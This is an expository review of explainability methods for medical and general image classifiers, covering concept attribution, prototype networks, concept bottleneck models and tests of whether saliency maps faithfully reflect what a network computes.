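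The local maps work only for convolutional networks. A vision transformer, the main alternative design, splits the image into patches and mixes information between them at every layer, so the value at one position may reflect evidence from elsewhere. *ConEx* offers only class-level explanations for transformers, and Visual-TCAV doesn't yet support them. *ConEx* was tested on images of everyday objects, dogs, and birds, so its performance on medical images is unknown.

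### CE-FAM: imitating a vision-language model

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, do without example images altogether. They attach a small branch network to the classifier and train it to turn the classifier's activations into the vector that CLIP would produce for the same image. CLIP represents text in the same space, so the branch can score any phrase:

concept score = (branch's vector for the image) · (CLIP's vector for the phrase)

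Applying Grad-CAM to a concept's score instead of the class logit shows where the concept is in the image. To measure the concept's contribution to the prediction, the method ranks the channels by their importance to the concept, masks the top ones one at a time and records how far the class probability falls. Because it masks channels rather than image regions, it can in principle separate the contributions of two concepts in the same place.

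Joining attribution maps with named concepts can help explain a classifier's mistakes. When a ResNet-50 labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch, the concept "yellow" counted heavily against the correct class, and hiding the yellow patches corrected the prediction.

However, CE-FAM's regions are often wrong. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared them with human outlines on a scale where a random region scores 0 and an ideal one scores 1. For ResNet-50, only 24.7% of the regions scored above 0.5, even when the researchers took the best of four candidates. An older method, which matches each concept to single channels, reached 19.9%. CE-FAM did best on whole objects (43.6%) and worst on colours (11.4%), for which the older method reached 27.0%. Poor performance on colours would be a serious weakness in dermatology, where colour is an important sign.

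The researchers had no correct answers for the contributions, so they could judge those only by inspecting examples.

### A pipeline for skin lesions

The fullest medical example is ExAID, which Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2022) built to explain classifiers that distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles. DFKI, the German research centre that develops it, had support from the dermatology departments of two university hospitals.

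ExAID has three parts. The first detects clinical signs, such as streaks or a blue-whitish veil, with concept vectors averaged over 200 training runs. The second makes a concept localization map for each sign, using blurred patches with soft edges instead of black squares. The third grades each sign as absent, moderate or strong, using thresholds from the training data, and checks whether TCAV's derivative is positive or negative to decide if the finding supports the diagnosis. It then writes a sentence reporting the findings, with contrary ones after the word "despite".

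These contrary findings can alert a doctor to a mistake. In one case, the network misclassified a lesion as a naevus, but the sentence listed streaks, irregular dots and a blue-whitish veil as evidence against that diagnosis.

The grades are easy to misread, though. "Strong evidence of streaks" means that the network's activations strongly indicate streaks, not that streaks had a strong influence on the diagnosis. ExAID uses only the direction of a concept's influence because the researchers had no meaningful scale for its size. Visual-TCAV's attributions might provide one.

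The researchers tested ExAID on a network trained on photographs from derm7pt, PH² and the much larger ISIC 2019 collection. They used about 7,500 images in all, including the test images. The table compares the network's diagnoses with its detection of three signs. The F1 score is high when the network finds a sign reliably and raises few false alarms. The researchers averaged it over "present" and "absent", so guessing scores about 50.

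| Test photographs | Diagnosis (AUC) | Streaks (F1) | Pigment network (F1) | Dots and globules (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| derm7pt and PH² | 0.85 and 1.00 | 71 | 79 | 63 |
| ISIC 2016 | 0.92 | 57 | not labelled | 53 |
| ISIC 2017 | 0.70 | 52 | 50 | not labelled |

(The perfect AUC is for only 40 PH² photographs.)

The ISIC 2016 results are the most worrying because the diagnoses were accurate but the concept detectors were barely better than chance, so a doctor could receive a correct diagnosis with an unreliable explanation. Lucieri and colleagues think the main cause is that image collections label the signs differently. If so, some of the apparent errors are disagreements between the people who labelled the images. The researchers also point to artefacts in the ISIC test photographs, of a kind they had removed from the training data.

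The maps were imprecise too. Some matched the experts' outlines well, but most highlighted slightly different regions, and some had stray spots outside the lesion. The researchers say many of the highlighted areas could plausibly show the sign. They had not yet asked medical experts to evaluate the system in practice.

*Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes a newer system that gets its concept scores from a CLIP-based model and uses the language model DeepSeek to write a full report. Three dermatologists praised its interpretability. But a language model might add a plausible finding that the classifier never detected, whereas ExAID's rules limit its reports to the signs on their list.

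### Named or discovered concepts?

Named concepts let a doctor test a specific suspicion. A doctor who suspects that a melanoma classifier uses ink can collect photographs of ink and measure its contribution. A discovery method might never produce a concept for ink. De Santis and colleagues note that such methods often miss the concepts of interest even when they matter for the task.

As with TCAV, the list of concepts may be incomplete. If the toy network's developers tested only irregular pigment, Visual-TCAV would give it 2 of the 4 points, and they might suspect that they had missed a concept. But the gap is only a hint, since attributions for different concepts can overlap, and De Santis and colleagues say their method can't verify that the tested concepts cover everything the model has learned. Concept Relevance Propagation would assign the ink's 2 points to some channel even if no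 one had thought of ink.

The network's concepts may also differ from the ones people use. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) criticises post hoc concept methods for assuming that a model's concepts match human expectations. The sideburns vector shows how that assumption can fail. Discovery methods rely on it less while they search, but the problem returns when someone has to name the concepts they found.

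Automation introduces errors from other models. If *ConEx* leaves a clinical sign out of an explanation, the classifier may not have used it, GPT-4o may not have proposed it, or GroundedSAM may have failed to find it. The paper also warns that social biases in the language and vision models could carry over into the explanations. Kuroki and Yamasaki found that CLIP tends to respond to the prominent features of an image and miss finer ones, which could be a serious problem for signs as small as microaneurysms.

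Using doctors' own labels avoids those errors, but Lucieri and colleagues warn that dermatologists trained in one school may reject an explanation based on another school's concepts.

The two approaches can work together. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind Visual-TCAV, describes a method that extracts concepts automatically and then scores them with standard concept attribution methods. Participants in the paper's user study found these concepts easier to understand than those from other discovery methods. A hospital could test the signs its doctors expect a classifier to use, then run a discovery method to look for anything they hadn't thought of.

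## The case for building location and concept into the model

Every explanation described so far comes from a procedure applied to a finished classifier. The result depends on choices that have no effect on the diagnosis, such as LRP's propagation rules or the example photographs behind a concept vector. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when health or liberty is at stake, developers should build models whose own calculations people can follow instead of explaining finished ones.

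### Why Rudin objects to explaining black boxes

Rudin's central argument is that a post hoc explanation, being simpler than the model, must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If a tenth of the explanations are wrong and a doctor can't tell which, the doctor has little reason to trust any of them.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions using features the model doesn't use. In Rudin's example, a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again might use only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so an explanation based on race could match the predictions fairly well and still misdescribe the model. The same could happen with ink and irregular pigment if they usually appear together.

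She criticises attribution maps for leaving out too much. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on a single photograph of a dog look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might think it explained the prediction.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against methods like LIME, which fit a second, simpler model to the classifier's output. It is weaker against class activation maps, which divide up the logit exactly if the network has the right final layers. These maps are incomplete rather than wrong, and combined explanations are meant to supply what they omit. The larger the errors in a combined method, the more Rudin's argument applies to it. CRAFT's factorisation, for example, fails to reconstruct a large part of the activations.

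Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful data, not images. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs. More generally, she suggests that a finite dataset often allows many models that are about equally accurate, and that a large enough set of them probably includes an interpretable one, though it may be hard to find. Short rules won't work for images, because single pixels mean nothing to a doctor. Her example for images is a prototype network, a design she helped to develop.

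### How a prototype network works

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with stored parts of training images. It handles a new image in five steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid, typically 7 by 7. Each cell holds a list of numbers that describes one patch.
2. The network computes the squared distance, d², between each patch's numbers and those of each stored prototype.
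3. It converts each distance into a similarity score.
4. For each prototype, it keeps the highest score anywhere in the image.
5. It multiplies these scores by class weights and adds them up to get the logits.

The formula for step 3 is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If d² is 0.5, the similarity is about log(1.5/0.5) = 1.10. If d² is 4, it is about log(5/4) = 0.22. The score falls quickly as the patch moves away from the prototype.

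We can give the toy melanoma network two prototypes in place of its averaging step. One is a patch from a training photograph of an inked mole, with pigment and ink values of (3.5, 4.5). The other is a heavy ink mark on bare skin, with values of (0, 6). The similarity scores for the toy photograph are:

| Prototype | Top-left (4, 4) | Top-right (0, 0) | Bottom-left (0, 0) | Bottom-right (0, 4) | Highest |
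|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inked mole | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| Ink on bare skin | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If both prototypes have a melanoma weight of 1, the logit is 1.32. Each row of the table is a small heatmap showing where the match is, and the stored patch shows what it matched. ProtoPNet therefore gives both a location and a concept, although the concept is an unnamed example. The network adds up these scores to reach its answer, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

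Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, one term pulls each training image towards at least one prototype of its own class, and another pushes it away from the prototypes of other classes. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. Otherwise, a prototype would be a list of numbers with no picture to show a doctor. Chen and colleagues prove that if the replacement moves the prototypes only slightly, it doesn't change predictions that were correct and fairly confident. The last stage adjusts the weights that connect prototypes to classes, pushing the weights between each prototype and the other classes towards zero. This discourages the network from classifying a lesion as a melanoma because it doesn't look like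 an ordinary mole.

ProtoPNet learned to classify 200 species of birds, using ten prototypes per species. It recognised one red-bellied woodpecker partly by its head (similarity 6.5) and wing (4.4). Depending on the convolutional layers, its accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points above an ordinary network's to 3.5 points below. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes a user might have to inspect.

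### Prototypes in medical images

ProtoPNet was harder to apply to mammograms than to birds. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained a plain ProtoPNet to classify the margins of breast masses as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with spikes radiating outwards). Accuracy on the validation images was high, but the network relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. A built-in explanation doesn't stop a model from learning the wrong thing, but here it let the researchers see the problem.

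Their solution was to have a radiologist mark the relevant part of the margin in 30 images. During training, the new model, IAIA-BL, pays a penalty whenever a prototype responds outside the marked area. It also averages the top 5% of similarity scores instead of keeping only the highest, which made training more stable. A final layer, trained separately, computes the risk of cancer from the three margin scores:

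malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

The data came from 484 patients at Duke University's hospitals. The researchers started with 1,136 images but excluded 620 whose margins were obscured or of a rare type, and they tested the model on 78. These are the results, alongside those of an ordinary VGG-16 network explained with Grad-CAM:

| | IAIA-BL | Plain ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
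|---|---|---|---|
| Margin type (AUC) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Malignancy (AUC) | 0.84 | not reported | 0.87 |
| Highlighted area inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Highlighted area on the relevant margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

Radiologists scored 0.91 on malignancy. With so few test images, the confidence intervals for IAIA-BL and VGG-16 overlap widely, so the results don't establish whether IAIA-BL is less accurate. VGG-16's score may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose its best version using the test images.

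The improvement in location is large, but Barnett and colleagues trained the model to highlight what the radiologist marked. This result shows that developers can steer a prototype network towards relevant tissue. Pixels outside the highlighted area may still have affected the similarity scores.

A later design, PIP-Net, drops the separate prototypes. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, wanted to avoid prototypes that stand for several different things in the real world. Their network treats each channel of its last convolutional layer as a prototype and makes the channels compete at every position, so that one patch can't match them all strongly. Training also shows the network two altered views of the same patch and rewards it for assigning both to the same prototype. The logit for a class is

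logit = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

where sₖ is the strongest match for prototype *k* and every weight is zero or positive. A prototype can add evidence for a class but never subtract it. If nothing in the image matches, all the scores stay low and the model can abstain.

*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to bone fractures and skin cancer. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks, reproduces some of the results. Several fracture prototypes correspond to the Weber types that doctors use to classify ankle fractures. One skin prototype corresponds to coloured patches, which are a shortcut because they appear only in photographs of benign lesions.

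According to Elhadri and colleagues, medical prototype networks often learn many irrelevant prototypes and have difficulty picking out the region that matters. Image size is one obstacle, since most of these networks build on layers trained on images 224 pixels wide, while a mammogram has millions of pixels. Prototype networks also don't account for how the parts relate to one another. *GRAPE* (2026), a model for medical diagnosis, adds a graph to its prototypes, which could help capture those relationships.

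### Matches that mislead

Suppose someone washes the ink off the mole in the toy photograph. Its values change from (4, 4) to (4, 0), and its similarity to the inked-mole prototype falls from 1.10 to 0.05, so the match depended heavily on the ink. But the original explanation showed two moles side by side, and a doctor would probably have assumed that the network was comparing the moles themselves. A single distance combines all the properties of a patch, much as a heatmap combines all the channels.

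Real networks also find matches that people don't see. Elhadri and colleagues describe a test in which ProtoTree, a bird classifier that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, gave similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often encounter prototypes that have no clear meaning.

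Researchers have proposed several repairs, and Elhadri and colleagues collect many of them. One is to show several example patches for each prototype, so that users can look for what the patches share. Another is to score colour separately from shape and texture. A developer can also change one property of the image at a time and check whether the prototype still responds, as we did with the ink. This last approach seems the most informative because it tests the match instead of relying on someone's impression of it.

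The highlighted location can also be wrong. ProtoPNet enlarges the similarity grid and draws a box around the brightest part, but the match also depends on pixels outside the box, because each grid cell is computed from a much wider area of the image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* argues that the prototypes in existing networks localise to the entire image and that the pictures are misleading.

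Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark that alters the background outside the highlighted box and measures how much the prototype's score changes. If the box contained all the evidence, the score would stay the same. One fix is to train the network to give the same match when the rest of the image is hidden. Another is to compute a Shapley value for each pixel's contribution to the similarity score, but this reintroduces a post hoc method and the need to choose a baseline. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* instead changes the architecture to limit how much of the image each cell can use.

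These problems weaken Rudin's claim that the explanation is the model's actual computation. The claim is true of the last steps, where the network compares distances and adds up scores. But an ordinary convolutional network computes the patch features, and its millions of weights are still hard to interpret. The prototypes can also change when developers retrain the same model, as can the concepts from sparse autoencoders.

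### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model avoids nameless prototypes by fixing the concepts in advance and basing the diagnosis on their scores alone. With a linear final layer,

logit = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where cᵢ is the score for concept *i*. The toy network would be a model of this kind if its developers had trained the two channel averages to match doctors' labels for irregular pigment and ink. The contributions of pigment and ink to its logit would then get their names from the training labels instead of someone's later interpretation. IAIA-BL is partly a bottleneck model too, since it predicts cancer from three named margin types.

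The explanation can mislead if the concept scores carry information about anything other than the named concepts, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the toy model has only one concept, irregular pigment, and its training rewards correct diagnoses as well as correct concepts. The network might learn to output 0.9 for irregular pigment with ink and 0.7 for the same pigment without ink. Both scores count as "present", so the concept predictions look correct. But the final layer can use the difference to raise the melanoma score when there is ink, and a doctor reading the explanation would see only "irregular pigment".

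Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove this signal, but also any information about how severe a finding is. Another safeguard is to train the concept predictor first and keep it fixed while training the final layer. Barnett and colleagues did this so that the malignancy labels couldn't bias the margin scores. Some leakage could still remain, because a score trained only on pigment might be higher when ink is nearby.

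Standard bottleneck models also discard location. The network usually averages its feature maps before predicting the concepts, so an explanation might report "blue-whitish veil: 0.8" without showing where the veil is. Running Grad-CAM on the concept score gives a map, but often a poor one. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier studies in which attribution methods and other tests showed that bottleneck concepts often don't correspond to the relevant part of the image. For example, a model could predict a bird's beak colour from its plumage if the two always went together in training.

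### Keeping the location

The remedy resembles class activation mapping. Instead of averaging first and predicting concepts afterwards, the network can predict the concepts at every position and leave the averaging until later. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, use this approach to convert an existing classifier without any human concept labels:

1. A GPT language model lists visual features for each class.
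2. For each training image, the researchers draw a red circle at each of 49 positions and use CLIP to score how well every feature matches the circled area.
3. A new layer learns to reproduce these scores from the classifier's own feature maps. It computes a weighted sum of the channels at each position, which gives one map per concept.
4. The model reduces each map to a single number, and a linear layer computes the class from those numbers.

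Multiplying a concept's number by its class weight gives its contribution to the prediction, and the concept's map shows where the model found it. On ImageNet, the converted ResNet-50 was 76.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the original. On birds, it was half a percentage point less accurate than the original.

The ImageNet result is weaker evidence for the concepts than it looks. The model had 4,741 concepts, each a weighted sum of ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels. That many sums can preserve nearly everything in the channels, so the final layer might do well even if some of the concepts were misnamed. In a stricter test that limited each class to a few concepts, the converted model was 75.3% accurate, compared with 74.4% for the original features under the same restriction. For birds, the restricted converted model was 1.6 points less accurate than the restricted original.

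Benou and Riklin Raviv also compared their heatmaps with outlines of objects in ImageNet. The heatmaps labelled 76.9% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 73.0% for the best of six attribution methods. But for this test the researchers replaced the concepts with class names, such as "an image of a goose", so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would locate a goose's beak or a streak within a mole. The researchers tested no medical images.

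Zhang and colleagues' model, SL-CBM, makes its concept maps in a similar way but learns from human labels. It also penalises maps that spread many concepts over the same position. On everyday photographs with 18 labelled attributes, it identified concepts with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for an earlier model, CSS. It was also slightly better at naming the object.

Zhang and colleagues say that SL-CBM also locates concepts better than the other models, but their results are mixed. When they divided the overlap between the map and the human outline by the total area the two covered, SL-CBM scored 16.2% and CSS, with Grad-CAM maps, scored 17.1%. Dividing the overlap by the highlighted area alone gave SL-CBM 44.6% and CSS 39.3%. So more of what SL-CBM highlights is correct, but it probably misses more of the concept. Its class maps also aren't an exact breakdown of the class score, because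 the model mixes the concept maps with a summary of the whole image before it classifies.

### ViConEx-Med

*ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) provides the most thorough medical test of built-in concept maps. It uses a vision transformer with a concept token for each concept, such as "blue-grey" or "haemorrhage". Each token is a list of numbers that the model updates with information from the image's patches, and the attention weights show how much each patch contributes. Each concept's map is based on these weights.

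The full model has a second set of tokens, which start from descriptions of the concepts. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, and a medical image-and-text model converted them into numbers. Training penalises tokens that become too similar, to keep two concepts from highlighting the same area. The model produces the final map by combining the attention weights of both sets with a class activation map for the concept, then smoothing the result across related patches.

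Training requires only labels for whole images, such as "contains red", but testing the maps requires outlines, which few medical collections have. The researchers therefore created SynSkin, a set of 10,015 artificial skin lesions. They took lesion shapes from real photographs, placed them on 29 skin tones and filled them with up to six colours that matter in diagnosing melanoma. Because software painted each region, its exact outline is known, and someone without medical training can check it.

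The table shows how accurately the full model detected concepts and how well it located them. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so 100 is a perfect match.

| Images | Concepts | Accuracy | Best ordinary network | Dice | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Colours | 85.2 | 87.2 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| derm7pt | Colours | 85.3 | 85.8 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
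| PH² | Colours | 84.9 | 86.5 | 77.2 | 71.6 |
| SynSkin | Colours | 99.7 | 99.98 | 65.1 | 60.6 |
| ISIC 2018 | Skin structures | 88.2 | 88.0 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| DDR | Retinal lesions | 70.3 | 73.0 | 40.2 | 38.2 |

The maps were the best on five of the six collections, usually by a small margin. They were worst for the retinal lesions, probably because these are often tiny. On SynSkin, the model almost never missed a colour, but its maps overlapped only moderately with the painted regions, so a correct concept score doesn't guarantee a correct location.

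The PH² result is tentative because the test set had only 21 images. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when a concept is rare, since "absent" is usually the right answer. On PH², the model's AUC for detecting colours was only 0.60, compared with 0.86 for the best ordinary network.

ViConEx-Med predicts concepts but not whether a lesion is a melanoma. Patrício and colleagues present it as a tool for sorting patients before diagnosis. It can show a doctor where it found blue-grey, but it makes no diagnosis that this finding could explain. Adding a final layer to predict the diagnosis from the concepts would turn it into a full bottleneck model, and its developers would then have to deal with leakage.

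### Labels and accuracy

The designs that require the least annotation need little more than diagnoses. ProtoPNet and PIP-Net learn their own prototypes, and Benou and Riklin Raviv get their concept labels from CLIP. But someone has to interpret the prototypes or check CLIP's labels, and CLIP tends to miss fine details. IAIA-BL needed a radiologist to label the margin of every mass and to make the detailed markings on 30 images. Those markings seem a good use of a radiologist's time, given how much they improved the model's ability to locate the evidence.

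A concept bottleneck model usually needs images labelled with both concepts and diagnoses, which Patrício and colleagues describe as scarce in medicine. They had to add even simple colour labels to derm7pt and HAM10000 themselves.

The accuracy results don't show a consistent loss from making models interpretable. ProtoPNet was more accurate than some ordinary networks on birds and less accurate than others. IAIA-BL's AUC for malignancy was 0.03 lower. That is smaller than the 5% to 7% loss Fotopoulos cites, but it was measured on images from at most 75 patients. Developers can sometimes recover part of a loss by using an ordinary network as a teacher. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes a version of ProtoPNet for mammograms that learns from a more flexible network.

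A bottleneck model's accuracy depends partly on how much information its concepts carry. A short list of clinical signs is easy for a doctor to check but may omit something that predicts the disease. A list of thousands can match the original network's accuracy, but few doctors would read it, and they could miss a shortcut among the many small contributions. If a model with a short list is as accurate as an unrestricted one, the list may be complete, or the concept scores may be leaking other information. Zhang and colleagues found that two of the three bottleneck models they tested became less accurate when they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. They attribute the drop to poorly learned concepts, but leakage would have the same effect.

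## Whether the explanations match what the model computes

A combined explanation uses an attribution method to divide the classifier's score into parts and a concept vector to name them. Using both could correct errors. For example, a map of where the network found "pigment" might show that the vector actually represents ink. But the errors of the two methods could also add up, since an explanation that uses a bad vector can credit the wrong concept even if the attribution is perfect.

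### Scrambling the network

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for attribution maps that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. Researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compare the maps from before and after. If the map stays the same, it can't be describing what the network learned. In the "cascading" version, they randomise the last layer first and work back towards the input.

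In the toy melanoma network, the weights for pigment and ink are 2 and 1, and the map's values are 3 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right. If we change the weights to −1 and 3, those values become 2 and 3, so the brightest quarter is now the one with the stray ink mark instead of the one with the mole. A method that only traced the edges in the photograph would produce the same map for both networks and fail the test.

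A method can pass this test even if its maps are wrong. For example, one that always overstated the influence of ink tenfold would still give different maps for the two networks.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied the test to chest X-rays. They used 10,675 images for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 for pneumonia, and put eight attribution methods through four tests:

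- **Localisation.** The map had to match the area that experts marked better than an "average mask" did. This mask is the average of all the experts' markings in the training and validation data, so it ignores the patient's image.
- **Weight randomisation.** Once every layer was random, the map had to resemble the original no more than maps of two different patients resemble each other.
- **Repeatability.** Two networks of the same design, trained separately, had to give maps with a similarity above 0.5, where 1 means identical.
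- **Reproducibility.** Two networks of different designs had to do the same.

The table gives the similarity after randomisation, with the limit for passing in brackets. The last three columns show the diseases for which the method passed the other tests.

| Method | Randomised, pneumothorax | Randomised, pneumonia | Beats average mask | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.250 (0.239) | 0.173 (0.200) | neither | neither | neither |
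| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314) | 0.253 (0.315) | neither | neither | neither |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 (0.239) | 0.230 (0.212) | neither | neither | neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.567 (0.501) | 0.324 (0.600) | neither | neither | neither |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435) | 0.369 (0.542) | neither | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359) | 0.234 (0.299) | neither | pneumonia | neither |
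| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627) | 0.494 (0.564) | neither | both | pneumonia |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631) | 0.723 (0.646) | both | both | pneumonia |

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test for both diseases, but only by 0.005 for pneumothorax. XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over regions of the image, had the best localisation scores, with 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average mask scored 0.142 and 0.465. But XRAI failed the randomisation test for both diseases, so a hospital that chose it for its localisation would get maps that change little when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad and the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients matched the experts' boxes better with random weights than with trained ones.

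Repeatability is harder to interpret, because two equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence, in which case their maps should differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the maps need not agree, but consider some agreement desirable. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), the same group retrained a network on randomly flipped labels. Grad-CAM's maps again changed most, while those from the plain gradient and XRAI barely changed.

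Visual-TCAV uses Integrated Gradients, but the failure Arun and colleagues found may not carry over. They applied the method to pixels, where its formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map tends to resemble the input image. Visual-TCAV applies it to feature maps, which change when the model's weights do. *ConEx* uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which Arun and colleagues did not test.

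### Comparing maps with radiologists

The best-known comparison of attribution maps with doctors is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues. One group of radiologists outlined findings on chest X-rays as the reference, and three others marked the same images as a human benchmark. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes the "hit rate" as how often the most representative point of a map, or of a radiologist's marking, falls inside the reference outline. Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven attribution methods did worse than the radiologists on the ten findings tested. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes.

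Grad-CAM maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested a convolutional network and a vision transformer on 520 findings from the same benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. Both networks passed the randomisation test. When the researchers scrambled only the final layer, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer.

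Hit rates varied widely with the finding. The convolutional network's map located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the hospital that supplied the training data, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time at two hospitals in Vietnam.

Even the high figure may mean little, because the heart is in roughly the same place in every X-ray. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this effect by drawing a box around the bright part of each map, then moving the box elsewhere without changing its size. If the moved box matches the radiologist's box just as well, the map adds nothing beyond a typical position. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position always counted as correct. Class activation maps beat the moved box for two of the other seven findings, and Grad-CAM did so for three or four, depending on how Qiu measured overlap.

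The test is hard but possible to pass. On the images from Saporta and colleagues' benchmark, radiologists beat the moved box for four to seven of the seven or eight findings that could be tested, depending on how Qiu drew the boxes and which group of radiologists served as the reference.

### A map can miss the lesion and still be right

These comparisons measure plausibility, which is how well a map matches what an expert would mark, rather than faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computes. Lago and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies sick patients from patient information in the background of the image. A map highlighting this information would not overlap with any tumour, but it would faithfully explain a bad classifier. Arun and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own localisation scores, because a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax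 but lies mostly outside the area experts mark.

This makes one of Lago and colleagues' recommendations questionable. They want evaluators to check plausibility before faithfulness and to show doctors only the methods that pass both. If the classifier is flawed, evaluators who follow that order could reject a method for revealing the flaw.

Chapagai and colleagues' results help narrow down the cause of a miss. Their convolutional network has the same kind of final layers as the toy network, so its class activation map adds up exactly to the logit minus a constant, and Grad-CAM is the positive part of that map. The arithmetic therefore can't explain why the brightest point fell outside the outline 42.5% of the time. Either the network relied on something outside the outline, or the bright grid cell contained information from elsewhere in the image.

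A class activation map can be exact about the network's last grid and still be only a rough guide to the pixels, because each cell in that grid draws on a wide area of the image. Qiu covered the X-ray one square at a time, using a 16 by 16 grid, and recorded how much the class score changed. For a network of the same design, the rank correlation between these changes and the class activation map was 0.22, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of the disagreement could be due to the covered squares, which make the image unnatural.

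Improving a map's appearance can also make it less faithful. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies the class activation map by a second map that shows where the X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. These are the results for the same network:

| | Class activation map | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes that overlap the radiologist's by at least 10% | 53% | 57% | 64% |
| Rank correlation with the covering test | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

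PACE multiplies an attribution map by a second map. It finds the disease more often but matches the classifier less well, because the classifier never used the second map. Its advantage in overlap also disappears if the boxes are drawn by a different rule. PACE doesn't use concepts, but Visual-TCAV and *ConEx*, which do, also multiply an attribution by another map. Theirs comes from the classifier's own activations, which should be safer. PACE's results still mean that a neater heatmap isn't evidence of a better explanation.

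A plausible map can also accompany a wrong prediction. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, about half to two-thirds of the networks' reported findings were false alarms. The researchers tried to separate correct findings from false ones by how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. At the training hospital, this gave AUCs of 0.48 and 0.52 for the two networks, about the same as guessing (0.5). Using the networks' own confidence instead gave 0.65 and 0.66. The researchers point out that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the disease, and that this evidence is also in the chest. An accurate map of that evidence would therefore look normal.

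### How concept vectors vary and mix

Concept vectors depend on choices unrelated to the classifier, such as the set of example images. In *ConEx*, the match between concept vectors and new examples rose from 0.55 with 10 examples to 0.68 with 50, then only to 0.71 with 200. Fifty examples may be hard to find in medicine, as they were for some signs in the PH² photographs.

The score also depends on the layer. For a vision transformer, it was 0.49 at the first layer, 0.54 at the sixth and 0.40 at the twelfth. For ResNet-50, it varied only from 0.63 to 0.68 over the last three layers tested.

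The credit a concept receives also depends on the layer. De Santis and colleagues found that attributions were usually highest in the final layer, but that "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes contributed more to "golf ball" in earlier layers. The difference may be real, because a network may detect dimples early and merge them with other features later. But it means a concept can have several scores for the same prediction, so "dimples contributed 30%" means little without the name of the layer.

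Collecting more examples reduces random variation but doesn't make the vector purer. In the toy network, an impure ink vector exaggerated ink's role. An impure pigment vector can hide ink's role.

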